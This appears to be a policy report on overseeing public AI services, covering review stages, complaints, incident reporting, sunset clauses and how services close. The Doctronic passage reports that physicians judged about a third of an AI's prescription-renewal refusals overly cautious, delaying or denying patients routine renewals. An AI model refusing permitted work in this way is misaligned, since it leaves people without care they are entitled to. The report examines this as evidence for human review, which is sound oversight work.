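| 2. Review afterwards | 500 | Over 99 percent | 99 percent | 39 percent |
| 3. Sampling | 100 a month | 99 percent | 63 percent | 10 percent |

The first stage protects patients best because the physician can stop a bad prescription, but 100 patients are enough to reveal only fairly common errors. The second stage can reveal rarer errors, but only after the patient has the medicine. The third is mostly useful for noticing that the app has become worse.

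The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe the stages for this type of pilot a little differently, with two physicians approving each prescription in the first stage, weekly reviews in the second, and monthly audits of at least 10 percent in the third. If an update introduced a fault, a daily review could catch it after one day's patients had received their prescriptions, but a weekly review might not catch it until a week's patients had.

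To leave the first stage, the app must agree with physicians at least 95 percent of the time and never miss a "hard stop", a rule that makes it refuse a case or hand it over, for example if the patient is pregnant. With 100 prescriptions, the result depends partly on luck. An app with a true agreement rate of 92 percent would reach the 95 percent threshold about 18 percent of the time. An app with a true rate of 96 percent, roughly what Nolla reports from earlier cases, would fall short about 21 percent of the time. The FAQ page refers to "hundreds of cases", which would be a better test. With 300 prescriptions, the 92 percent app would reach the threshold only about 3 percent of the time.

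Reviewing every case in an earlier Utah pilot uncovered both questionable renewals and apparently unnecessary refusals. The pilot uses Doctronic's AI to renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases. Physicians agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations but considered 31 percent of the AI's refusals overly cautious. Per 1,000 requests, that is about 65 renewals that the first physician questioned and about 87 refusals that seemed unnecessary. A review of only the prescriptions would have missed these refusals, which left patients without a routine renewal or waiting longer for it.

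Doctronic also has a higher figure of 97 percent, which counts a renewal as appropriate if either of two physicians accepted it. The second physician reviewed only cases in which the first had asked for more information, so the second review could raise the rate but not lower it. The 97 percent figure would meet the acne pilot's 95 percent standard, while the lower figure would not. A deployer therefore has to define agreement as well as set the threshold.

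Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the medical licensing board, reports that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other, and that an independent evaluation had begun. In April 2026 the board had asked the state to suspend the pilot and complained that it had learned of it only after launch.

Doctronic could originally move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total. Its list had 191 drugs, so physicians might have reviewed prescriptions for some of them only once or not at all. The state has since tightened the rule to require 250 prescriptions for each group of drugs. The district office faces the same problem with its three languages, because 500 answers a month could include only a handful in the least used one.

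The office could copy the stages. Midwives would approve every answer to the first 100 women, read every answer to the next 500 within a day, and then move to the monthly sample. Early users would wait longer for replies, and the office would have to tell them so. Even reviewing every answer would miss errors that the conversation doesn't reveal, such as advice that seems good only because a woman left out her most important symptom.

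### Complaints from people who cannot read or fear losing the service

Women know things that reviewers cannot see, such as whether they understood the advice and what happened after they followed it. But many will not complain. Rao and colleagues cite research that found people may not report problems if reporting is too much work or they don't know they can.

Utah sends general concerns about a pilot to one office, complaints about a licensed practitioner to another, and complaints about deceptive business practices to a third. A patient whose skin reacts badly to a cream has to work out which office to contact. Patients can also ask for a free video or phone consultation with a physician at any hour. These consultations probably produce more useful reports than a complaint address, because the patient gets help in return.

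Some of the women who use the district chatbot cannot read, and a husband or neighbour reads the messages to them. A written complaint would have to go through the same person. The office therefore offers several spoken routes:

- At every check-up, the midwife asks whether the chatbot told the woman anything that worried her or turned out to be wrong.
- A woman can ring a number and hang up, and somebody who speaks her language calls back, so she needs no phone credit.
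- Each month, staff phone 50 users chosen at random, including women who have stopped using the chatbot and may have stopped coming to the clinic.

Women may also worry that they will lose access to the chatbot or annoy their midwife if they complain. The office can reduce this fear by sending complaints to a small team that has no power to remove anyone from the service, and by recording them under the woman's code instead of her name. It should also publicise complaints that led it to correct something, because examples are more convincing than promises. Some women will still stay silent, so staff phone users who have not complained.

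### Which incidents to report, to whom and how fast

One workshop participant told Rao and colleagues that the plan for responding to a detected anomaly was unclear. Utah, by contrast, requires a company to report a critical system failure, data breach or severe adverse event to the state within 24 hours. The AI then stops acting alone, and physicians go back to reviewing everything.

The district office cannot copy the second half of this rule. With 10,000 conversations a month, midwives would have to check about 330 answers a day, or 11 hours of reading at two minutes each. Its own rule has three levels:

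| Level | Example | Report to | Deadline | Immediate action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | A woman or baby suffers serious harm, and the chatbot's advice may have contributed; or women's messages leak | Head of maternal health, funder and health ministry | 24 hours | Pause the chatbot; an automatic reply gives the clinic's number |
| Serious | The chatbot gives unsafe advice, and no serious harm is known | Head of maternal health | 3 days | A midwife phones the woman the same day |
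| Minor | The chatbot gives the wrong opening hours | Supplier | Monthly list | The supplier corrects it |

The words "may have contributed" mean that the office can report harm without first proving that the chatbot caused it, which could take months. The time limit for reporting starts when anybody involved, including a midwife or the supplier's helpdesk, learns of the incident. Otherwise the supplier could investigate for weeks before telling the office.

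Pausing can also do harm, because women lose a source of advice. If the cause is clear and narrow, such as wrong information about one medicine, the office can block that topic and leave the rest running.

### Why most incidents go unreported

In a hypothetical month, the chatbot gives 100 harmful answers. Thirty women notice that something went wrong, ten of them connect it with the chatbot, five know where to complain, and two do. If the office advertises the complaint line and gets four complaints the next month, the chatbot may be no worse than before. Complaints help the office find particular faults, but it needs the random sample to estimate how many harmful answers the chatbot gives.

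Organisations also have reasons not to report incidents. Participants in the NIST workshops mentioned a lack of incentives to report, and said that much of the relevant information is proprietary. Legal exposure can be another deterrent. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the contract for the acne pilot, forbids Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service. This protects patients but also gives the company a reason not to record doubtful cases. Utah therefore has outside auditors examine the app's decisions, using records without patients' names, instead of relying on the company's reports alone. A deployer can also discourage reporting by accident if it rewards a supplier for having few incidents. Utah writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by passing fewer cases to a human.

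Even an organisation that wants to report harm may not know where. In the US, manufacturers of medical devices must report deaths and serious injuries to the Food and Drug Administration, generally within 30 days. The rule covers an AI system only if it counts as a device. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the acne app raises the question of whether it does. Utah cannot settle that question, because a state agreement cannot waive federal law.

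Several international databases track AI incidents, including the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards, the AI Incident Database and a tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Rao and colleagues cite work showing that each database has its own inclusion criteria, and workshop participants complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Bad advice to one pregnant woman almost never makes the news, so a low number of health incidents in these databases is weak evidence that AI in health is safe.

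Even a perfect reporting system would miss some harm. If the chatbot's reassuring tone led one woman in 50 to delay her clinic visit by a week, no woman could tell that it had affected her. Only a very large trial could detect such an effect.

### A one-page quarterly report

Utah expects companies in its AI programme to publish quarterly reports. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, each report should give at least the current stage of the pilot, the dates and results behind each move to a new stage, and a general description of cases where a human reviewer disagreed with the AI. It should also compare how often reviewers disagreed with the AI to how often they disagreed with each other. If two physicians disagree on 8 percent of cases, an AI that disagrees with them on 9 percent is doing about as well as a colleague would.

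Utah's list has no figures on use or complaints. The district office should add them. The example below is an invented report for July to September 2027.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Status | Running, with no pauses and no change to the model |
| Use | 50,000 women offered the chatbot since launch; 10,000 have sent a message; 30 percent of those wrote again after 31 to 60 days |
| Test questions | 200 questions, ten runs each, every month; no unsafe answers |
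| Random sample | 6 of 1,500 answers unsafe, and at most 3 in any month (the limit is 5); the true rate may be as high as 0.8 percent, or about 80 answers a month |
| Danger signs | 600 conversations read, 11 with unsafe advice, mostly about swelling |
| Agreement between reviewers | Two midwives read the same 150 answers and disagreed on 2 |
| Complaints | 23, of which midwives collected 15 at check-ups |
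| Incidents | None severe; 19 serious, of which midwives found 17 by reading conversations and 2 came from complaints; 18 reported on time |
| Correction | The supplier will change the advice on swelling in October |
| Next decision | Results and decision on renewal by 31 March 2028 |
| How to complain | Ask any midwife, or ring the complaint number and hang up for a free call back |

In this example, midwives found 17 unsafe answers by reading real conversations, while the test questions revealed none. An office that published only the test score would have reported no unsafe answers for the quarter.

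The office should publish the same items every quarter, so that it cannot drop a measure when the numbers get worse. Its auditor should recalculate a few figures from the records each time, as Utah's office does with the key figures that companies send it. The report leaves out clinics and dates for individual incidents, because in a small district they could identify a woman. Clinics can put the page on the wall, and the office can record a two-minute spoken version in each language for the complaint line.

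## Setting an end date and deciding on renewal

By March 2028, the district office should have a usage audit, the results of its trial and a year of quarterly reports. None of these requires anyone to decide what happens to the chatbot. The service will continue as long as the office pays the supplier's invoices, whatever the results.

A sunset obligation requires a deployment to end on a set date unless someone decides, based on published evidence, to renew it. Without such a rule, a service usually continues until somebody acts to stop it, as New York's MyCity chatbot did.

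### What the rule has to settle

The first term should last only as long as it takes to collect the evidence needed for a renewal decision. If the district chatbot had a six-month term, few of its users would have given birth by the end, so the owner could submit only figures on use, and the funder would have to renew without evidence that the chatbot worked. The office's 18-month term leaves time for the births and for three months' notice between the decision and the end date.

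Later terms can be longer. If each review costs $60,000, a yearly review adds 15 percent to the chatbot's running cost of $400,000 a year, and a review every three years adds 5 percent. The funder can call an earlier review if the supplier replaces the model or the office offers the chatbot to a new group.

The rule should list the evidence, or the owner will submit whatever looks best. The district office makes four items due on 15 March 2028:

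- the usage audit
- attendance in both the chatbot group and the comparison group
- error rates and incidents for each quarter
- the full cost, including the time of midwives and office staff

The funder should judge attendance against the comparison group, and not only against the 45 percent in the register entry.

The owner proposes renewal and the funder decides. The owner has spent two years on the chatbot and the supplier has income at stake, so neither should decide alone. The funder may have announced the grant with pride, so it isn't neutral either and has to publish its reasons.

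The rule also has to cover cases where no evaluation arrives. The simplest method is to have the supplier's contract and the budget expire on the same day as the service. The service then closes unless somebody signs a new contract.

### The American deadline of 3 April 2026

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending and management, ran the closest real test of such a rule. OMB's Memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), gave agencies 365 days to document minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI. Agencies had to "safely discontinue" any use for which they could not do so.

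AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal or other significant effect on people's rights or safety, such as their access to housing, a job or government services. The agency has to test the system before deployment, write an impact assessment, monitor for harm, train the operators, maintain human oversight, offer people an appeal where appropriate, and take feedback from users.

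An agency can avoid some or all of this in three ways:

- **Pilot.** A pilot of limited scale and duration is exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies it. The memorandum sets no maximum length.
- **Waiver.** The chief AI officer can waive a safeguard for a specific system if it would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must renew the waiver every year and report it to OMB.
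- **Determination.** OMB presumes that certain uses, such as biometric identification, are high-impact. An official can conclude in writing that a particular one is not, and the agency must publish a summary of the reasons.

This is weaker than a sunset obligation. The deadline came only once, so a tool that passed in 2026 has no further end date. The agency has to state the benefit it expects but not show that the tool delivered it, so it could comply fully with a tool that helped nobody. The agency also judges itself. Under the memorandum, the chief AI officer is told to "champion" the agency's AI goals and also grants the waivers.

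### What the agencies did

Many agencies were far from ready at the start of 2026. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), by the Washington think tank Brookings, analysed the inventories in which agencies list their uses of AI. Forty-one agencies reported more than 3,600 uses, 445 of them high-impact. Over 85 percent of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Some agencies may have done the safeguard work without recording it, but others had not done it. None of the FBI's nine high-impact uses had a completed impact assessment, according to MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025*.

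After the deadline, FedScoop, a news site on federal technology, asked 28 agencies what they had done. The table draws on its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Some agencies appear in the table more than once.

| Response | Agencies |
|---|---|
| Ended, paused or withdrew some uses | Labor and NASA, by their own account; Veterans Affairs (four high-impact uses retired or moved back to before deployment); State (one former pilot) |
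| Removed the high-impact label, so the rule no longer applied | Environmental Protection Agency (one use); Energy (two) |
| Still listed a high-impact use with gaps in its safeguards | NASA; State; Environmental Protection Agency |
| Had identified no high-impact uses | National Science Foundation; Nuclear Regulatory Commission; Small Business Administration |
| Neither replied nor posted an update | Transportation; Commerce; Health and Human Services; Justice; Homeland Security |
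| Used a waiver | Energy (one) |

The deadline led agencies to document more AI uses than they ended. Veterans Affairs filled in the safeguard fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help staff review colonoscopies and breast exams, and withdrew or retired four. Patients and auditors can now read something about the 90. It is harder to tell how many uses ended because of the deadline, since agencies regularly drop tools anyway. About 9 percent of the uses in the inventories compiled before the deadline were already retired, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

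Some of the relabelling was probably right. The Department of Energy's two uses were versions of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, at a national laboratory, and an office assistant doesn't seem to belong in the same category as medical devices. The department's one waiver was unnecessary, because it covers a document search tool that the department lists as not high-impact.

Other relabelling is harder to defend. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* found that the Department of Health and Human Services classed only two of its nearly 450 AI uses as high impact, and neither had been deployed yet. The department dropped the special risk label from a system that extracts information about parents separated from their children at the border. It argued that the system only pulls data from notices and is not a principal basis for any decision. That may be true, but a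 missed or garbled detail could still slow down a family's case.

Agencies across the government listed 110 uses that were presumed high-impact but that they determined were not, and many gave the "principal basis" wording as the reason. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. Her test would cover many more tools, some of them trivial. But it would leave agencies less room to argue that a tool isn't high-impact, which matters when the same agency applies the test and benefits from the answer.

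### After the deadline

The Department of Homeland Security posted its update in July 2026, three months late. Its earlier inventory listed 238 uses of AI, including 55 that were high-impact and 49 that were presumed high-impact but determined not to be, according to Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*.

FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes some endings that the update did record. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) retired "Hurricane Score", which it had used since 2019 to rate from one to five how likely a person was to abscond during their immigration case. It also retired a tool for screening job applicants' résumés after about six months at most. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings researcher, could only guess that Hurricane Score had not helped as intended. Like Britain's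 welfare prototypes, it ended without a published result, even after seven years of use.

An exemption for pilots needs a maximum length and a ban on moving a working service back into it. Otherwise a deployer can escape the deadline by changing one word in a register, as New York could keep its chatbot in "beta". ICE moved a licence plate reader that had been operational since September 2025 back to "pilot" and deleted its safeguard entries, all of which had read "in-progress". Customs and Border Protection removed the high-impact label from an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and erased the safeguard information it had already published.

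In August, the federal personnel office told agencies that most uses of AI in hiring, including evaluating applicants, are generally not high-impact. According to *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026), the office reasoned that an official who independently reviews the data and the logic provides the justification for the decision. This is a fair account of a careful official, but one with 400 applications and a ranked list may do little more than accept the ranking. The memo then exempts the tool from the monitoring that could reveal this.

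The Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses by April. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) describes the agency's $300,000 pilot with the software company Palantir to detect fraud in pandemic loans. The agency had left the pilot out of its inventory, and its managers argued that flagging loans as possibly fraudulent was not high-impact. The agency's inspector general disagreed, and also found that the agency had no process for identifying high-impact uses. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations. It had already announced in July that it was expanding its work with Palantir.

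By October 2026, the rule looked weakest at Homeland Security. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the department and ICE have not met even the administration's minimal standards of transparency. Wilkinson (2026) writes in *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* that a new policy lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the policy's requirements, including those on prohibited uses.

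### A British fraud model with no end date

Since 2021, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has used a machine-learning model to check requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. An advance is a repayable sum that helps people manage until their first payment. The model flags the requests with the highest risk of fraud, and a member of staff decides whether to pay.

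Auditors had estimated that about 100,000 fraudulent claims cost the department between £98 million and £147 million in the first 18 months of online applications. By 2024-25, new controls had cut annual fraud to between zero and £60 million.

The model accounts for a small share of this. In its first published figures, the department credits the model with directly saving less than £5 million over three years, or under £1.7 million a year. The savings came from about 7,000 requests that staff rejected after the model flagged them, fewer than one in 500 of all requests. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, asked whether the savings exceeded the cost, and the department did not say.

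The department admitted in its fairness analysis that the model "is not working as effectively as we would expect". The model flagged claimants aged 35 and over more often than younger ones, although those flags were less often correct. It also flagged foreign nationals more often than British ones, but staff rejected flagged requests from both groups at the same rate. The department promised to retrain the model and to publish an assessment of its effectiveness during 2026, but kept using it in the meantime.

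There is a case for keeping the model. A spokesperson told Trendall that it is three times better at identifying fraud risk, but did not say what it was being compared with. It may also deter some fraudsters, who would not show up in a count of rejected requests. Had the department given the model a three-year term in 2021, it could have made these arguments in 2024, alongside figures for savings, cost and errors by age group, and perhaps won a renewal. Instead, the public had a figure for the savings after nearly five years, but still had none for the cost.

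This system affects claimants directly, unlike the prototypes the same department dropped in early 2025, which a few of its staff had tried. The department was quicker to end those prototypes than to decide whether this system was worth having.

### When silence should mean closure

If the owner of the district chatbot submits nothing by 15 March 2028, the office will have to decide whether to close it or pay for another year without knowing if it works.

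Another year costs $400,000. If the chatbot works, the office values the extra antenatal care at $1 million, a net gain of $600,000. If it does not, the office loses the $400,000. With p as the chance that it works, the expected result of another year is:

p × $600,000 − (1 − p) × $400,000 = p × $1,000,000 − $400,000

This is zero when p is 40 percent.

| Chance that the chatbot works | Expected result of another year |
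|---|---|
| 20 percent | −$200,000 |
| 40 percent | $0 |
| 50 percent | +$100,000 |
| 60 percent | +$200,000 |

The break-even chance is the cost divided by the benefit, so it depends on how large a benefit the office expects. The $1 million figure assumes a five-point rise in attendance. The PROMPTS trial in Kenya suggests a rise of 3.4 points for routine care, which would be worth $680,000 on the same scale and would raise the break-even chance to 59 percent.

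Missing evidence lowers the chance that a service works, though an enthusiastic owner might still put it at 50 percent and argue for continuing. Suppose one in ten owners of working services misses the deadline, and four in ten owners of failing ones do, because they have less to gain from meeting it. Out of 100 services, half of them working, the owners of 5 working and 20 failing ones would submit nothing. A service with no evidence then has a 5 in 25, or 20 percent, chance of working, and continuing it for another year loses $200,000 on average.

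The argument for closure depends on failing services missing the deadline more often than working ones. If both missed it equally often, the chance that a service works would stay at 50 percent and the office should keep the service running. A fairly small difference would be enough to justify closure. If 10 percent of working services and 15 percent of failing ones submitted nothing, the chance would fall to 40 percent. Pritchett's model of sponsors who avoid evaluation gives a reason to expect a gap at least that wide, although nobody has measured it for AI services.

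### One extension

Sometimes the evidence exists but is late, perhaps because the clinics were slow to send their registers. The office would lose $200,000 on a six-month extension if the chatbot does not work and gain $300,000 if it does. If good results then allowed two more years, the office would gain another $1.2 million. If the extension is certain to produce the results, it is therefore worthwhile when the chance that the chatbot works is above about 12 percent. Continuing without evidence is worthwhile only when that chance is above 40 percent.

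That calculation assumes that a closed chatbot stays closed. If the office could restart it for free when the results came in, paying for the six months in between would make sense only if the chance was above 40 percent.

The weak point is the assumption that the results are certain to arrive in time. If the chatbot has a 20 percent chance of working, the extension is worthwhile only if the results are more than about 42 percent likely to arrive in time. That is a reasonable bet when the trial has finished and one clinic is late, but a poor one when the owner has already missed a deadline and no trial is under way. The district rule therefore allows one extension of up to six months, for a trial already in progress, and requires the funder to publish the reason and the new date. A second extension would always look cheap when requested, so if the rule left open the possibility of more, the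 end date would soon have no effect.

### Expiry dates in law

Legislatures have used sunset clauses for decades, with mixed results. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 set 16 surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. It extended the other two repeatedly, once for only three months. They lapsed in 2020 because the House and Senate could not agree on another renewal.

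The 2015 renewal was more than routine, because Congress used it to end the bulk collection of Americans' phone records under one of the powers. The expiry date gave Congress an occasion to act, but the information that changed members' minds came largely from Edward Snowden's leak of classified documents two years earlier.

In Texas, most state agencies are abolished after a set period, usually 12 years, unless the legislature passes a law to continue them. A standing commission with its own staff reviews each agency beforehand. Most agencies survive, often with changes to how they work. Since most do something the state needs, a high renewal rate does not by itself mean that the reviews are empty. Better signs of a real review are that the terms change and that some agencies are ended.

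Both examples are American and concern surveillance powers and whole agencies, so they are weak evidence of how often an AI service would win renewal. But they suggest that end dates tend to be extended when nobody has to submit evidence. OMB's memorandum also sets an end date without this duty. Its council of chief AI officers ends after five years "unless otherwise authorized by the OMB Director", who does not have to review anything first.

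### Services that people rely on

The most serious objection to ending a deployment automatically is that its users suffer for an official's mistake. If the head of maternal health forgets the renewal deadline, she keeps her job, but a woman who is seven months pregnant loses her source of advice.

The cost of closing the chatbot suddenly can go into the calculation. If closing it would cause $100,000 worth of confusion and extra calls to clinics, continuing for another year would be worthwhile at a 30 percent chance that it works, instead of 40 percent. Even 30 percent may be too low, because closing a year later could cause the same confusion. Most of the harm comes from closing without warning. To reduce it, the office can tell women the end date when they sign up, use the three months after the decision to warn them, and stop taking new users before it stops answering existing ones.

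Nor does reliance prove that women benefit. If the chatbot wrongly reassures them, it does more harm the more they trust it.

The objection is much stronger when a service has replaced an earlier process. Before Britain's fraud model and the controls around it, everyone who wanted an advance had to attend a face-to-face meeting. If the model expired overnight, the department would have to either do without one of its checks or bring back the meetings, which would delay money that people need for food and rent. Such a service needs a fallback that is named in the rule from the beginning and kept usable. The district chatbot is an easier case because the clinics never stopped seeing women.

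A few services, such as one that routes emergency calls, may have no safe fallback when their end date arrives. For these, the penalty for missing evidence should be something other than closure. The funder could appoint an outside evaluator at the deployer's expense and keep the service running for a fixed period while the evaluator works. Someone other than the deployer would have to decide which services qualify, ideally before launch, because deployers facing closure are likely to believe that theirs does.

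## Closing a service without abandoning its users

The district office chose the chatbot's end date, so it can warn women before the service closes. But a supplier can collapse at any time. In March 2020, the Rwandan government signed a ten-year agreement with Babyl, the telephone health service whose user figures are hard to reconcile. Babyl stopped taking calls three and a half years later.

Patients dialled a short code to book, and a nurse or doctor phoned them back. If a patient needed medicine or a test, Babyl sent a code by text message, and a Babyl agent at a partner clinic or pharmacy looked it up. The AI had a supporting role. Babyl described it as a triage tool that improved the questions patients were asked and produced standard notes for other clinicians. *Digital Primary Health in Rwanda* reports that, before the halt, the service had reached 450 of Rwanda's 510 primary health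 facilities and over 80 percent of its clients were members of the public community health insurance scheme.

### Babyl's last month

Babyl's British parent company, Babylon, lost $221.4 million in 2022. The New York Stock Exchange delisted it in June 2023, and a rescue merger failed in early August. On 7 August, Babyl told its staff by email that it would begin "winding down Babyl Rwanda" while looking for a new owner, according to Telecare Aware's *Babylon Health files for US Chapter 7 bankruptcy, winding down Babyl Rwanda*. Two of Babylon's American companies filed for liquidation two days later.

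On the day of the email, Rwanda's health minister met Babyl's managing director, Shivon Byamukama, to make a contingency plan. Two weeks later, The EastAfrican quoted Byamukama as saying that operations continued "without interruption" while she talked to investors. A former employee told allAfrica that Babyl ceased operations around 7 September. When allAfrica published its report, Babyl had still made no public statement, and the ministry was advising sick people to go to the nearest health facility.

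Patients therefore had at most a month's warning, and only if they followed the business news. Byamukama's statement was probably true when she made it, and a company looking for a buyer has good reason not to frighten its customers, but the statement left patients less prepared than the staff.

Accounts of what happened next conflict. Steiny Wellsjo and colleagues report that a Rwandan company, Irembo, took over Babyl's operations in 2023 and that Babyl handled 25 percent of outpatient consultations by 2024. *Digital Primary Health in Rwanda*, which lists Irembo among its researchers' employers, describes a halt in September 2023 "for system redesign". Irembo may have taken over the company without reopening the phone lines. The halt is better supported, since the former employee and later reviews also describe one.

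### How good the care was

Steiny Wellsjo and colleagues had actors phone Babyl and also visit ordinary clinics with the same scripted symptoms. The 131 actors made 1,461 visits to 81 randomly chosen health facilities between June 2022 and February 2023, half with a malaria script and half with a script for a cold. The same actors mostly did both kinds of visit, so differences between patients could not explain the results.

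For malaria, correct care meant ordering a malaria test, which clinicians did in about 93 percent of visits, whether in person or by phone. For a cold, it meant ordering no unnecessary tests or medicines, which clinics managed in 14 percent of visits and Babyl in about 42 percent. Babyl's clinicians also asked more questions in less time. With Babyl, the actors waited about an hour less and paid roughly 20 percent less for malaria care and 40 percent less for a cold.

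In some visits, the actors asked for an antibiotic they did not need. In clinics, asking raised the chance of getting one by 18 percentage points for malaria and 7 points for a cold. By phone, the increases were 2 and 3 points, small enough to be due to chance. Clinicians who worked in both settings mostly said they felt less pressure to agree over the phone.

Babyl did badly in two other ways. A third script described diarrhoea so severe that Babyl's own rules required an in-person visit, but its clinicians referred only 2 of 144 callers. This script had no clinic comparison. In 24 percent of phone visits, the actors went to a health facility for their medicine or test and found no Babyl agent. Because the actors were healthy, the comparison cannot show whether real patients recovered faster.

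Vota rightly concludes that evidence of impact does not guarantee survival. But Steiny Wellsjo and colleagues published their paper in August 2025, nearly two years after the halt, so nobody negotiating over Babyl in August 2023 could have read it. The paper probably would not have saved the company anyway, because Babylon owed one creditor, AlbaCore, more than $300 million, and better treatment for colds in Rwanda did not help repay that debt.

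It is less clear whether Babyl could have survived alone. The comparison covered what patients paid, not what each consultation cost Babyl. Under Vota's article, a commenter who appears to have worked there blamed Babylon's debts and said the Rwandan business should have been built to stand alone. He also doubted that telemedicine could cover its costs without middle-income customers. Vota replied that governments should pay for it.

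### What patients went back to

*Digital Primary Health in Rwanda* draws on interviews with 192 people at 12 health centres, including current and former users, people who had never signed up, clinic staff and Babyl's agents. The interviews ended in January 2023, eight months before the halt, so they show what patients would have found at the clinics but not what patients or clinics did afterwards.

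Clinic staff could not see Babyl's consultation records. "We don't know what the doctor prescribed or why patients were referred," one said. Unless somebody transferred the records later, a Babyl patient who followed the ministry's advice arrived at a clinic that had no record of their Babyl consultations. Some users had already gone back to their clinics because they found Babyl's process confusing or Babyl did not treat chronic illness.

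The researchers also conclude that problems such as absent agents and poor integration with clinics contributed to Babyl's closure. The interviews are weak evidence for that, because nobody taking part knew that Babyl was about to close, and Babylon's finances are enough to explain the timing. The counts are also unreliable, since one table lists eight Babyl agents and another lists 14.

Mulisa, Mutabazi and colleagues report in a Rwandan university magazine that the government has since been rolling out its own digital health system, e-Ubuzima. They do not say how many of Babyl's patients it reached.

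### Notice and referral

A deployer can agree a closure procedure with its supplier before launch, while the supplier still wants the contract. Its first part is a notice period long enough for current users to finish what they started.

About 6,000 women become regular users of the district chatbot over 18 months, or 333 a month. If each joins in the third month of pregnancy and gives birth six months later, about 2,000 are using it at any one time. If the office stops taking new users on 31 March 2028, when it announces its decision, and closes the service on 30 June, only the roughly 1,000 women who joined between January and March will still be pregnant. Keeping the service open for another three months, until they have all given birth, would cost $100,000, or $100 per woman. Phoning them would be much cheaper, at $10 a call.

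The second part is referral by phone. A member of staff calls each woman, starting with those who have recently mentioned a danger sign, and tells her where her clinic is, when her next check-up is due and whom to ring with questions. The caller doesn't mention the pregnancy until the woman herself is on the line, because she may share the phone.

If the supplier suddenly collapsed, the office could not quickly phone these women, because its own records contain only their codes. The supplier should therefore also give the head of maternal health a sealed list of codes and phone numbers every month, to be opened only if the service fails.

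In Rwanda, notice would have mattered most to patients who were waiting for test results or holding a prescription code that an agent had to look up. Referring patients with their records would have given clinics the histories they lacked, but not more nurses. The average burden may have been modest, because Babyl handled up to 4,000 consultations a day, or about eight for each of the 510 facilities.

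A clause requiring notice before a service closes is hard to enforce against a company that has run out of money. AllHere told the Los Angeles school district about its layoffs on the day the district switched off Ed, the company's chatbot. Longer notice would have spared the district some embarrassment, but it would have helped pupils less, since they could still use the rest of the website and ask their teachers.

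### Returning or deleting the data

The third part covers the records. Los Angeles's contract with AllHere had sensible terms on paper. Young (2024) reports in *An Education Chatbot Company Collapsed. Where Did the Student Data Go?* that it made all the project's data the district's exclusive property and required AllHere to delete a pupil's information on request. The district said the same protections would apply whatever happened to the company.

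Someone still has to delete the data, and AllHere had furloughed most of its staff. It is also unclear whether AllHere held every copy. Chris Whiteley, a former senior engineer at the company, alleged that Ed included pupils' personal details in every prompt, even when they were irrelevant. If a mother of ten asked about one child's timetable, he said, the chatbot processed data on all ten. He also said the chatbot shared data with other companies unnecessarily, and he showed journalists source code indicating that seven in eight requests went to servers abroad. Keierleber (2024), in *L.A. schools probe charges its hyped, now-defunct AI chatbot misused student data*, reports that the district's inspector general interviewed Whiteley in July 2024. The district defended its privacy practices but would not comment on the inquiry.

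Whiteley had lost his job at AllHere and may have had a grievance, but the code is stronger evidence than his word. If he was right, asking AllHere to delete the data would have removed only some of the copies. The contract would also have needed to list every company that received pupils' data and require each of them to delete it.

Character.AI, which let people chat with AI companions, served its users directly, with no school district or ministry in between. It announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Its creditors might then sell the users' conversations. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to a sale, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*.

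In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, the company said that the service would keep running and that users' data would move with it, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. Adults kept their companions, but a new owner got their past conversations. A rule requiring consent would have let users refuse the transfer, though it might have lowered the price and left less for creditors.

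The district office's contract should state that the supplier never owns the women's messages and cannot sell or transfer them, even if the company itself is sold. When the service closes, the supplier sends a final copy, and then it and the companies it rents models and servers from delete theirs. The auditor checks a sample of accounts, although nobody can fully prove that a copy no longer exists.

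The office should not delete everything, because nobody could check the closing report without the trial data and usage records. It can delete the text of the messages once the deadline for complaints has passed, and keep the coded records for five years.

### Taking over the service

The fourth part is a step-in right, which lets the public body run the service itself or hand it to another company if the supplier fails. Los Angeles already had much of what this right would provide. Its contract made the chatbot the district's property and promised the district a 2 percent royalty if other districts used it. But the district had no staff of its own to supervise the chatbot, so it could not safely run the service.

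A useful step-in right therefore covers people and accounts as well as code. The district office can require the supplier to deposit an up-to-date copy of the software and the model's instructions with a third party, and to use only licences that the office can take over. Once a year, another company starts the chatbot from the deposited copy and runs the 200 test questions on it. If that fails, the office finds out while the supplier is still there to fix the problem.

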